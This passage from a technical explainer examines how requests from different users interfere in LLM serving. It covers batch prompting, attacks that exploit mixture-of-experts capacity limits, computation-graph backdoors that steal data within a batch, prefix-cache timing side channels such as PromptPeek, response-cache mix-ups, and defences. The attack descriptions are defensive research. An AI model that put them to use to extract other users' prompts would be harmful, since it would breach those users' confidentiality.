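Batching can also improve accuracy. In *SCBO* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Max predicted answers to social survey questions more accurately when similar questions were grouped than when they were asked one at a time, at every batch size tried. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy improved up to about 8 to 16 questions per batch, then levelled off or fell slightly. *Auto-Demo Prompting* (2024) suggests that such gains arise because the model writes its answers in order, so earlier questions and answers serve as worked examples for later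 ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.3% with similar questions grouped in sixteens and 88.4% with single questions.

These gains are also interference, though they are welcome when one person owns all the questions. At the help desk, the same mechanism could make a refund more likely for a customer whose mail happens to follow three justified refund requests. Order matters because the first customer in the list has no earlier answers to benefit from. The average can stay stable while this happens, since a model can gain on some messages and lose on others.

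A more serious error is to attach an answer to the wrong message. If the model skips Q2 and labels its answer to Q3 as A2, the splitting program sends one customer's details to another. Counting the answers would reveal a missing one but not a swap. No published study seems to measure how often this happens. Accuracy tests usually don't distinguish it from other errors, because they mark a correct answer in the wrong place as wrong. GPT-4o's collapse in *BatchGEMBA* could be partly due to such mismatches, though poor judgement would also produce a low score.

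### Hardware batching and attention masks

A server can avoid all these effects and still process many requests at once by using hardware batching. The processor loads the model's weights from memory once and applies them to many prompts, which remain separate token sequences.

Some servers lay several sequences end to end in memory and use an attention mask to keep them separate. The mask adds a term m(t, s) to each exponent in the attention formula, so that exp(xₜ·yₛ/√d) becomes exp(xₜ·yₛ/√d + m(t, s)). The term is 0 if tokens t and s belong to the same request and s does not come after t. Otherwise it is −∞, which makes the exponential, and so the weight, exactly zero. Unlike delimiters in a shared prompt, the mask enforces the boundary between requests, because the server sets it from its own record of which request each token belongs to and nothing a customer writes can change it.

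In a standard "dense" model, the layers outside attention handle each token separately. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that one user's data can hardly affect another's output in such a model. Exceptions arise when a step outside attention combines values from several requests, or when the arithmetic depends on batch size.

### Experts with limited capacity

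Many large models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS all have this design. If too many tokens go to one expert, the others sit idle, so some systems limit how many tokens each expert may take from a batch:

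capacity = kCBT/n, rounded.

Here B is the number of prompts, T the number of tokens in each, k the number of experts per token and n the number of experts. C is the capacity factor, and C = 1 gives each expert room for exactly an even share of the tokens. When an expert is full, the system sends further tokens elsewhere or lets them skip it, so one customer's tokens can displace another's.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, changed a model's answer to one prompt by choosing the other prompts in its batch. They used a modified version of Mixtral, an open-weight model, and controlled seven of the eight prompts, always putting the target last. The target asked for 1 + 1. After a random search, their text filled one expert and displaced a token of the target from it, which changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1. This was an easy case, because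 the model had originally given 2 a probability of only about 26% and 1 about 20%.

The attack needs a tight limit and an attacker who can repeatedly share a batch with the victim. It worked with C at 0.8 and 1.6 and failed at 2 or more. It also failed when the server shuffled the batch. Mixtral as released sets no limit, so it is not vulnerable to this attack.

Yona and colleagues showed that a related design, expert-choice routing, can reveal a victim's prompt. Each expert picks the tokens it rates highest from the whole batch. If an attacker's guess matches the victim's next token, the two can tie for the last place, and their order in the batch decides which one the expert takes. The attacker can detect this in the output for their own prompt. The researchers recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words this way.

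The researchers tested the attack under conditions far from those of a real service. They used two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router, and rounded internal values so that ties would occur. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could submit the victim's message repeatedly. The researchers say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems.

As far as outsiders can tell, current practice mostly removes the conditions for both attacks. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives 2 as a common capacity factor, and Hayes and colleagues' attack failed at that value. The paper also describes "dropless" routing, which processes every token. DeepSeek-V3's operators run extra copies of busy experts, although that alone does not prove that no token is ever dropped. Companies with closed models rarely publish such details.

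Some systems still limit how many tokens each expert processes. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) presents a system that drops less important tokens, but it runs on a personal device, where strangers are unlikely to share a batch. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) revives expert choice for models that refine many tokens at once. In one version, the routed experts left an average of 2.7% of tokens unselected. A service that let those experts choose among several users' tokens would recreate the dependence that Yona and colleagues exploited.

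### Model files that mix requests

The separation also depends on the model file. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can edit a model's computation graph, the list of operations it performs, can add a hidden step that copies data between requests. The step stays inactive until the attacker sends a secret trigger. It can then give the attacker another user's output or replace it.

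The attacker needs access to the model before the operator installs it. Küchler and colleagues think the main danger is in models that third parties convert or modify and then publish. Internal reviews may deter such tampering at leading laboratories. The attacker also cannot choose who shares the batch, which makes it hard to target a particular person.

The defence is a program that labels each user's input and tracks the labels through every operation. It only has to detect whether a value depends on more than one user, so it stores the lowest and highest label that reached the value. If the two differ, requests have mixed. This tracking is informative here because separate prompts should never interact in the computation graph, unlike inputs that share a prompt.

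The researchers ran the program on 1,680 model files from a public collection. It proved 361 of them free of mixing for the input sizes tested, found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. Nobody had tampered with the 269 leaking files. They used a form of compression that rounds values to a scale set by the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's extreme value changes the rounding for everyone. The leak may be hard to exploit, but it can occur in ordinary use, when an operator downloads such a file and serves several users with it.

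### Rounding that depends on server load

The last exception affects most services. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains that the programs that run a model often change the order of addition when the batch size changes, because that is faster. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

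The lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, using the setting that always picks the most likely token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used programs that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

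*MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in three small models, counting only up to the first difference in each answer. At 0.5% per token, about 63% of 200-token answers would differ somewhere if tokens changed independently. Most of these differences are probably trivial, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

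Strictly, this violates non-interference, because the presence of other requests can change an answer. The change depends on the number of those requests, not their wording, so a customer might in principle learn something about how busy the server is, but not what anyone wrote.

The effect on refusals is also far smaller than in batch prompting. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the same prompts under different batch conditions. In three small models, automatic scoring suggested 63 changes, of which a manual review accepted 17, or about 0.16% of all cases. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Kadadekar found no overall effect from varying the other requests in the batch, but that test could only have detected a shift of 4.7 percentage points or more, and requests were confirmed to have shared a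 batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes in that test, 28 were towards answering a harmful request, so a small effect remains possible.

Operators can remove this dependence on batch size, but doing so slows the model down. In the lab's test, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang, another program for serving models. *Batch Invariance*, a page in the documentation for the widely used server program vLLM, describes the feature as a beta that operators must switch on, and lists the hardware and models it supports. Most services therefore probably still have rounding that varies with load.

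### Asynchronous batch interfaces

Some providers offer a "batch" service, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. The provider processes the requests when it has capacity, often at a lower price. Each request keeps its own prompt and output, so this is not batch prompting, nor does "batch" here refer to a particular way of using the hardware. vLLM has a similar command that runs a batch of prompts and writes the results to a file, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*.

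The help desk could submit five mails this way as five requests. The provider might run them together on the same processors, with the small effects of hardware batching, but no mail would appear in another's prompt. Ordinary software would match each result to its request, so the model could not swap two customers' answers. However, the interface does not require a separate request for each mail. If the operator puts all five into one request, they share a token sequence just as they would in an immediate call.

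## Prefix caching: what shared computation reveals and who should share it

A server can share work between prompts even when each message has its own prompt. Every call the help desk makes for the furniture shop opens with the same instructions, which may be thousands of tokens long, and processing them again for each customer wastes time and money. With a prefix cache, the server processes them once and reuses the result. Later answers start sooner, so a recipient may be able to tell from the shorter delay that somebody else has sent the same text.

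### Keys, values and exact matching

In the attention formula given earlier, the weight that position t gives to position s depends on a vector yₛ, which engineers call the key of the token at s. Each token also has a value, a vector zₛ with the information that other positions can draw from it. An attention head's result at position t is the weighted average

o(t) = Σₛ≤ₜ a(t, s) zₛ.

This sum includes no position after t. Each layer computes its keys and values from the layer below's output, so in every layer a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains, and the server needs to compute them only once.

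The match must start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do you do?", in which the two occurrences of "do" have different keys and values. A prompt that opens with "Translate this sentence" therefore can't reuse anything from one that opens with "Help me translate this sentence".

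A model has to compute keys and values for the whole prompt before it can write anything. On a quiet server, this accounts for most of the time to first token, the wait before an answer begins. If a prefix is cached, the model only has to process the rest of the prompt. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the saving for a model with seven billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100. Caching a prefix of 2,119 tokens cut the time to first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds, and caching one of 1,447 tokens cut it from 104.1 to 38.7 milliseconds. A different server program on an Apple chip showed a larger drop, from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds, so the effect is not limited to one program.

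To find a match quickly, vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each block a hash, a short number computed from its content. If H is the hash function and Tⱼ the tokens in block j, then

h₀ = H(T₀) and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, Tⱼ).

Each hash includes the previous one, so a block matches only if all earlier blocks match. In a prompt of 2,119 tokens, a difference at token 1,990 still leaves 124 blocks to reuse, while a difference at token 5 leaves none. SGLang instead stores prefixes in a tree, which allows matches of any length. When space runs out, both programs discard the least recently used entries. By default, both reuse entries regardless of who sent the text.

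### Faults that change the answer

If the server stores keys and values accurately and retrieves the right ones, a prefix cache gives the model the same numbers it would otherwise have computed. Other people's messages then affect the timing of an answer but not its wording. Prefix caching is therefore mainly a risk to confidentiality, whereas batch prompting also threatens integrity.

Caching can introduce small errors. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, repeatedly sent identical texts to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When the response was fast enough to indicate a cache hit, each number differed from its usual value by about 0.0001 to 0.00001. They suspect that the cache stored its contents at lower precision. Such differences hardly matter for most uses, but they could let a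 recipient recognise a cache hit without timing the response.

Retrieving the wrong entry is more serious. Before version 0.7.2, vLLM used Python's built-in hash function. Python 3.12 made part of that function's behaviour predictable, which made it easier to find two different prompts with the same hash. According to *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the server could then reuse computation from different text and disturb later answers. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) adds that someone who knew a service's prompts could deliberately cache a prompt with the same hash as one of them. At the help desk, the model might then answer a sofa buyer as if their prompt had opened with the attacker's text.

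The entry rates the fault's severity at only 2.6 out of 10, and version 0.7.2 fixed it. Accidental collisions were never a practical concern. CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) estimates one collision per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages, or about one every three years at a billion requests a day.

### What an observer can infer from a hit

Suppose the help desk also offers live chat, and each prompt consists of shared instructions followed by a form with an account number and a month. An observer who knows the form could submit it with another person's account number. If the answer starts much sooner than it does for an invented number, someone has probably contacted the help desk about that account recently. The observer learns this without seeing the other person's question or answer.

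A miss is harder to interpret. It may mean that nobody sent the text, that the server has since discarded it, or that the request reached a different machine with its own cache. Repeating the test does not show which explanation is right, because the observer's first request puts the guess into the cache. Gu and colleagues point out that a later hit may come from the observer's own request.

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much the attacker already knows. In Addagada's comparison, which uses a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an attacker would have to search about 10⁸³ combinations to recover an unknown block of 16 tokens. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number in a familiar form, there are 10⁸ combinations. Checking one suspected account number takes one request, and checking a list of customers takes one request for each.

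Large blocks therefore protect free text much better than they protect forms. They still help somewhat with forms, because the observer has to guess every token in the block. If the account number shares a block with the customer's own words, the observer must guess those words too. The observer must also control the part of the prompt where the number appears, so a customer cannot simply substitute someone else's number if the help desk's software fills it in from the customer's login.

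### An audit of 17 providers

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers. For each test, they timed 250 requests that should miss the cache and 250 that might hit it. The expected misses used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody was likely to have sent before. For the possible hits, one account sent such a prompt, then a second account sent another with the same first 95%. They limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to first token.

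If the two accounts do not share a cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. This is the null hypothesis. The researchers tested it with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

D = maxₜ [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)].

Here F(t) is the share of responses that arrive within time t, so D is large if the possible hits tend to be faster. The p-value is the probability of a D at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The researchers required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, or a stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service, so false alarms were very unlikely.

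They found caching at eight of the 17 providers and sharing between unrelated customers at seven. The table shows the results across customers. The number of requests is how many times the first account had to send its prompt before the test detected sharing, or the largest number tried if the test detected none.

| Service and model | Requests by the first account | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
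| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷⁴ |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 25 | 0.41 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0.87 |

Replicate's p-value is the smallest the test can produce with 250 timings in each group, which means that each of the possible hits was faster than every miss. The two embedding services needed 25 requests, perhaps because they spread requests over several machines with separate caches. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku did share caches within an organisation, as OpenAI and Anthropic had documented.

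Each p-value is calculated from 500 responses, so a tiny one does not mean that an observer can reliably interpret a single response. To measure that, the researchers calculated average precision, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Most services scored around 0.8. The researchers also tried to recover an unknown prompt token by token, but they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single mistake invalidates every later guess.

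These results describe the services as they were in autumn 2024. Gu and colleagues reported them to the providers that October, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing the cache in its embedding service before the paper came out.

### Recovering prompts from the order of replies

Wu and colleagues recovered whole prompts from a server they ran themselves, using an attack they call PromptPeek. The attack relies on the order in which the server handles requests rather than on small timing differences. When several requests are waiting, SGLang can start with the one that has the longest match in the cache, which saves the most computation. An attacker sends a group of requests that differ only in their guess at the next token of someone else's prompt. The request with the correct guess matches one more token than the others, so the server handles it ahead of its turn. The attacker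 adds that token to the known text and repeats the process for the next one.

This probably works better than timing because the attacker compares requests that were waiting at the same time. A slow network or a busy processor delays them all about equally, whereas Gu and colleagues had to compare response times collected under changing conditions.

The researchers tested PromptPeek on Llama 2 13B with one A100 processor. An attacker who knew the template recovered all or part of the private input in 99% of cases. The success rate was 98% for recovering an unknown template from a known input and 95% with no background knowledge. In one case with a known template, 60 requests were enough to find a person's gender, age, weight and height. Other cases took far more requests, and Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*,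 give a figure of 148 to 306 per token.

The attacker had only an ordinary user's access but knew the server's rules for ordering requests and discarding entries. The victim's text must also stay in memory during the attack, which becomes less likely as more people use the server. An operator can remove the ordering signal by handling requests in the order they arrive, though cache hits would still be faster than misses.

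### What happens on a busy server

Other requests also make the timing signal harder to read. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this on a vLLM server that real users were using at the time. The main measure was

d = (mean miss time − mean hit time) / s,

where s is the typical variation in response times. With ordinary traffic alone, d averaged 0.78. When two programs sent continuous extra requests, it fell to 0.21. With four and eight programs it was 0.14 and 0.08, but these further drops could be due to chance. Most of the loss came as soon as there was sustained extra traffic.

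In a separate experiment, Abu Bakar calculated how often a randomly chosen hit would be faster than a randomly chosen miss. The figure was 65% with ordinary traffic. It fell to 53%, little better than guessing, when extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement, and was 57% at full overlap. On a larger, two-machine system, d fell from 3.42 to 0.51, which still leaves a usable signal. Two tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

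Abu Bakar does not regard load as a defence. An observer can combine several measurements or wait for a quiet hour. With two extra programs running, the cached request was the faster of a pair 63% of the time, and taking the majority of nine independent pairs would raise this to about 80%. The study does show that attack success rates measured on an otherwise idle test server can be much higher than those on a busy service.

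Server load does not obscure cache hits if the service reports them directly. Some providers state in each response how many prompt tokens came from the cache, often because they charge less for them. Gu and colleagues found no difference in response times at DeepSeek (p = 0.75), although its token counts showed that their requests had hit the cache. The same counts helped them confirm that DeepSeek did not share cached prompts between users. A service that passes such counts on to people who share a cache gives them an exact record of hits, even if it hides all timing differences.

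### Who shares a cache at each provider

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) summarises several providers' current rules, and the providers' documentation adds detail. Here, an organisation is an account under which many users share billing and administration, and a workspace is a subdivision of an organisation.

| Service | Requests that can share a prefix cache |
|---|---|
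| OpenAI | Same organisation |
| Anthropic's own API | Same workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Same organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | Same subscription |
| vLLM with default settings | Everyone who uses the server |

OpenAI also offers a prompt_cache_key field, which a firm can set to a different value for each of its customers to separate their requests. Anthropic recently narrowed its cache boundary from the organisation to the workspace, but only on some platforms. A firm that moves an application from Anthropic's API to Bedrock may therefore widen its cache scope without changing its prompts.

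### One account with many tenants

These boundaries separate the provider's customers, and the provider treats the help desk as one customer. The furniture shop and the travel agency have no OpenAI accounts, so requests made for them can share one organisation's cache. The provider knows even less about the people who write to the two firms.

*KeyPooling* (2026) examines this problem in relays, which are services that authenticate customers, choose a model provider and pay the provider's bill. The provider looks up cache entries by the identity it can see. If a relay sends many customers' requests under one identity, the provider can't separate their cache entries by customer. Agent software makes long prefix matches likely, because its public instructions and tool descriptions come before the user's private request.

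According to the security company Promptfoo, the researchers observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations through two provider interfaces. They had set up these gateways to pool customers, so the result shows that the leak is possible but not how common it is.

An operator can test its own system by having one tenant send a long prompt and another repeat it, then checking for a cache hit. A miss could mean that the lookup failed for some other reason, so the operator needs a control in which the same tenant sends the prompt twice and gets a hit. *KeyPooling* recommends testing the actual route to the provider, because two routes can use the same model name but handle identity differently. The same test would show whether a given use of prompt_cache_key prevents reuse.

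How much a pooled account exposes depends on what the tenants can see and control. A customer who receives an email an hour later cannot detect a saving of 100 milliseconds. A live chat user can time how long the first word takes to arrive, and a client firm with API access may be able to choose almost the whole prompt and read the count of cached tokens.

### A separate salt for each tenant

On a server of its own, an operator can separate tenants by adding a salt to the hash of the first block. A salt is an extra value that makes otherwise identical text produce a different hash. vLLM introduced an optional field for this, cache_salt, after a security report about timing leaks. If σ is the tenant's salt, the chain starts with

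h₀ = H(σ, T₀)

and every later hash inherits the difference. Requests with the same salt can share all their common text, and requests with different salts share nothing.

The service must attach the right salt to every request and keep tenants from choosing or guessing one another's salts. Addagada derives each salt from the tenant's authenticated identity and a secret on the server, which takes about 1.3 microseconds. People who share a salt can still detect one another's cache hits, so if the help desk gives the furniture shop a single salt, the shop's customers remain exposed to each other. A tenant may also notice when the server is busy, but not what other tenants have sent.

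*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that salts reduced the success of three published attacks to zero on all three models tested. But the salts also stopped tenants from reusing each other's cached computation for common prompts, which raised the median time to first token by about 45% for a model with 14 billion parameters.

How much of caching's benefit is lost by separating users' caches varies greatly with the workload. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit, because different users seldom send long identical openings. Chu and colleagues found this true of only some traffic. In a collection of long conversations, 31.5% of the text was reused from the same user's earlier requests and 9.5% from other users' requests. In a set of prompts with common task instructions, 63.1% of the text was reused, all of it between users. The help desk probably resembles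 the second case, since its instructions are long and a typical letter is short.

Addagada proposes leaving the shared instructions unsalted and adding the salt where the private text begins. If the private text begins in block k, that block's hash becomes H(σ, hₖ₋₁, Tₖ), and the later blocks are also private. With 2,000 tokens of shared instructions and 119 private ones, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With only 1,500 shared tokens, the proposal keeps about 63%.

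These are calculations from the earlier timings, not measurements. vLLM's salt currently applies only from the first block. The attack rates in the paper, 100% without the defence and 0% with it, follow from how Addagada built the simulation, so they add no evidence. But the argument from the hash chain is sound if the operator puts the boundary in the right place. A hit on the instructions would still reveal that somebody had used them recently, and could confirm a guess at instructions meant to be secret.

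An operator who cannot change the server can get a similar effect by putting a long random string, different for each customer, between the shared instructions and the private text. Anyone who does not know a customer's string can then match that customer's cached prompt only up to the string. Putting the string at the very start makes the instructions private too, but customers can then no longer reuse any of one another's computation.

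### Sharing only what seems safe

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, uses each block's content to decide whether users may share it. Every new block starts as private. Fixed rules first check for things like phone numbers, then a small language model checks for less obvious personal details. The main model reviews uncertain cases using the conversation as context. These checks run in the background without delaying answers, and blocks that pass become available to everyone.

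In multi-turn conversations, complete isolation increased the time to first token by 50% on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and by 118% on DeepSeek-R1. With SafeKV, the increases were 12% and 34%. Across several workloads, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as much text per second as complete isolation. On average, the attacker could not reliably tell a cache hit on sensitive text from a miss in more than 94% of test periods with SafeKV.

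SafeKV depends on its detectors to recognise what is sensitive. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple prompts but only roughly 50% accurate on longer ones that needed context. DeepSeek-R1 raised that to over 90%, but the system consults the main model only when the small one is unsure. Personal data is also a narrower category than confidential data. The furniture shop's discount rules may contain nothing that identifies anyone, but the shop would still not want the travel agency to confirm them.

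A further safeguard is meant to make a shared block private again if somebody appears to be probing it, based on the ratio of distinct users to hits. Chu and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of its trigger: the ratio rises above a threshold in one and stays below a threshold in the other. In their test, the safeguard reduced the attacker to guessing, but an operator could not build it reliably from the description.

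CacheSolidarity, from Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses a block without analyzing what the block means. The user whose request created a block owns it, and the system flags the block when a different user first reuses it. Other users can still reuse a flagged block, but they cannot continue from it into blocks that belong to someone else. If two customers have used the same form with different account numbers, the last block they share is flagged, and a third customer who tries one of those numbers cannot get a cache hit on the number.

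The researchers prove a form of non-interference for this rule. Let obs(c, r) be the sequence of hits and misses that an attacker's request r produces when the cache is in state c. Suppose states c₁ and c₂ differ only in the content of blocks that the attacker does not own. Then

obs(c₁, r) = obs(c₂, r),

as long as r does not hit the first block of a prompt or any block without a flag. Since the proof concerns the hits themselves, it covers token counts as well as timing.

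The first exception is a secret in the first block, which has no earlier block to carry a flag. This affected at most 1.35% of prompts in the datasets tested. The second is a correct first guess, made before anyone else has reused the text leading up to the secret. A popular form soon gets its flag, but a rarely used one may not. The researchers estimate that an attacker using a language model to guess the missing words could recover 3.24% of prompts on the first attempt. An attacker who already suspects a particular name can test it directly, without relying on a lucky guess.

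CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts with secrets, against 97.0% for the researchers' reconstruction of SafeKV. On average, the time to first token stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing, and the extra bookkeeping took 0.007 milliseconds per request. Reuse was up to 70% higher and latency up to 30% lower than with separate caches for each user.

Operators can also let the system switch off its protection when the server is too busy for hits and misses to differ visibly. The system bases this choice only on response times, so an observer may still recognise hits while the protection is off if the service reports cached tokens or handles requests with the longest match first.

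### Delaying answers to suspected probes

A server could also keep sharing everything and delay cache hits so that they look like misses. The provider would still save computation, but users would lose the quicker response. Mirage, the system by Yan and Zhang, therefore adds a delay only when a user account sends many different continuations of the same sensitive prefix. Someone searching for a secret has to try many continuations, while an ordinary customer usually has one question about one customer account.

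With the default settings, each account gets one new continuation without a delay. A second one soon afterwards triggers the protection, which holds back the first token until

max(actual time, Q),

where Q is slightly above the time within which about 97% of recent misses would have finished. Mirage delays the rest of the answer by the same amount, so that the later words do not arrive in a suspicious burst. It also releases simultaneous replies in random order, which removes the signal that PromptPeek uses.

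Mirage hardly slowed ordinary traffic, raising the median time from 54.4 to 55.2 milliseconds. On Llama 3 8B, a legitimate first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, and a request during an attack took 418. Under heavy load, a server using Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches, because it did not have to recompute shared text. Mirage reduced one attack's success rate against a model with 14 billion parameters from 92.4% to 0.2%.

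The remaining timing signal is small. A classifier given 20 measurements per guess scored 0.53 at telling hits from misses, where 0.5 is chance. The first guess is a larger weakness because it is not delayed, and one guess is enough to check an account number. An operator can fix this by delaying every request for sensitive text, but then legitimate customers also wait about 417 milliseconds. Mirage keeps a separate record for each authenticated user and pools anonymous traffic, so someone with many real accounts could get an undelayed guess from each.

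Mirage also depends on timing being the only evidence of a cache hit. The server still reuses the cached text, so an accurate count of cached tokens would reveal the hit that the delay conceals. A service using Mirage has to withhold the count or report the same count as for a miss.

### Choosing the group that shares

The right scope depends partly on which attacks the operator wants to prevent. SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage make it much harder to reconstruct an unknown letter, but each can still let an attacker confirm some single guesses. In a medical service, one confirmed guess may reveal the whole secret, such as that a named person has asked about a certain illness. Pennas and colleagues accept this limit and recommend full isolation where a service needs absolute security.

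More than one person can share a cache under full isolation. Yan and Zhang describe two doctors who both have the right to read a patient's record. They can share its computation because neither learns anything improper from the fact that the other has opened it, unless that fact is itself confidential. Gu and colleagues describe the opposite case, a company whose chief executive and other employees use the same organisation's cache. They suggest separate organisations for groups with different access to information.

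The help desk could apply the same reasoning with two levels of salt, if its server supported a salt in the middle of a prompt. The furniture shop's instructions would carry one salt, shared by all the shop's customers but not by the travel agency. A second salt, specific to each customer, would start at the first line of that customer's record. Two clerks handling the same refund could share a cache entry, but a manager's notes on the case would need a separate salt.

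## Response caching: when one user receives an answer made for another

A response cache reuses earlier answers, so a wrong match gives one user text that the model wrote for another. With a prefix cache, the model still writes every answer.

### Two customers with the same question

The simplest response cache uses exact matching. The service computes a key from the request and looks it up in a table. If the key is there, the service returns the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the model and stores the new answer under that key.

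Suppose the furniture shop gives its customers store credit, and the help desk computes the cache key from the text of the message alone. A customer asks, "What is my balance?" The model looks up the account and replies that it holds €240, and the service stores the reply. An hour later another customer types the same words, and the service sends them the first customer's balance, even though both customers logged in properly and nobody attacked the system.

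The answer depended on the account, which was not part of the key. Two requests should share an entry only if an answer that is right for one is also right for the other, so the key has to cover everything the answer depends on. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, write the key as

k = H(S(d, m), id),

where S turns the input d and its metadata m into one string, id identifies the user or group, and H computes the key. Among their design rules are that different groups must have different keys, and that S may give two inputs the same string only if they mean the same thing. For the help desk, a complete key has at least these parts:

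| Part of the key | Possible error if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Tenant | A traveller receives the furniture shop's cancellation terms |
| Customer and permissions | A clerk receives an answer drawn from a manager's file |
| Instructions | Customers receive a discount that the shop has withdrawn |
| Earlier conversation | "Can I still cancel it?" gets an answer about someone else's order |
| Model and settings | The service keeps returning answers from a model it has replaced |
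| Versions of tools and data | A customer hears that an order is open after it has closed |

The last row is the hardest to get right. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a question about the status of a work order. The wording is the same every time, but the right answer changes when the order closes, so comparing the texts more carefully cannot reveal that a cached answer is out of date.

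The service looks for a match before it runs the model, so it does not yet know which records the model would read and cannot include their versions in the cache key. But it can decide whether to store an answer after the model has written it. It should not store the answer in a shared cache if the model took an action or used a tool that returns private data. For example, if the service reused the message "I have issued your refund" for another customer, that customer would be told about a refund that was never issued to them.

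Results from public tools are easier to share, because a web search usually gives everyone the same results. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested a cache that kept search results for ten minutes. The cache removed 35.2% of the redundant searches in a question-answering service and cut total search time by 19.3%.

Exact matching with a complete key comes close to satisfying non-interference, because the model could have written the stored answer for the second user too. As with a prefix cache, a user can still tell from a fast reply that somebody asked the question before. If the service lets users store a new answer each time they ask, someone might also repeat a question until the model gives an unusual answer, which later users would then receive.

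### Matching by meaning

Customers rarely use identical words, so exact matching saves little on ordinary mail. A semantic cache also reuses answers for paraphrases. It compares the vectors that an embedding model E gives to the questions, which tend to point in similar directions when the meanings are similar. For a new question q and a stored question k, the cache returns k's answer if

cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ.

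The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and the operator chooses the threshold τ. "When will my sofa arrive?" and "What day is my couch coming?" should score high enough to share an answer.

GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache, finds the five stored questions whose embeddings are nearest to the new question's. A second model then scores them, and the cache returns the answer to the highest-scoring question if its score is at least 0.8. AWS, Azure and Alibaba offer simpler semantic caches that use a single embedding model. They sell these to operators such as the help desk, so a cache is usually shared by the users of one operator. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that one person seldom asks the same thing twice, so most of the savings come from sharing answers between people.

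How strict a similarity threshold is depends on the embedding model, because each model spreads its scores differently. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accepting the same 500 pairs of paraphrases required a threshold of 0.904 with one model and 0.556 with another.

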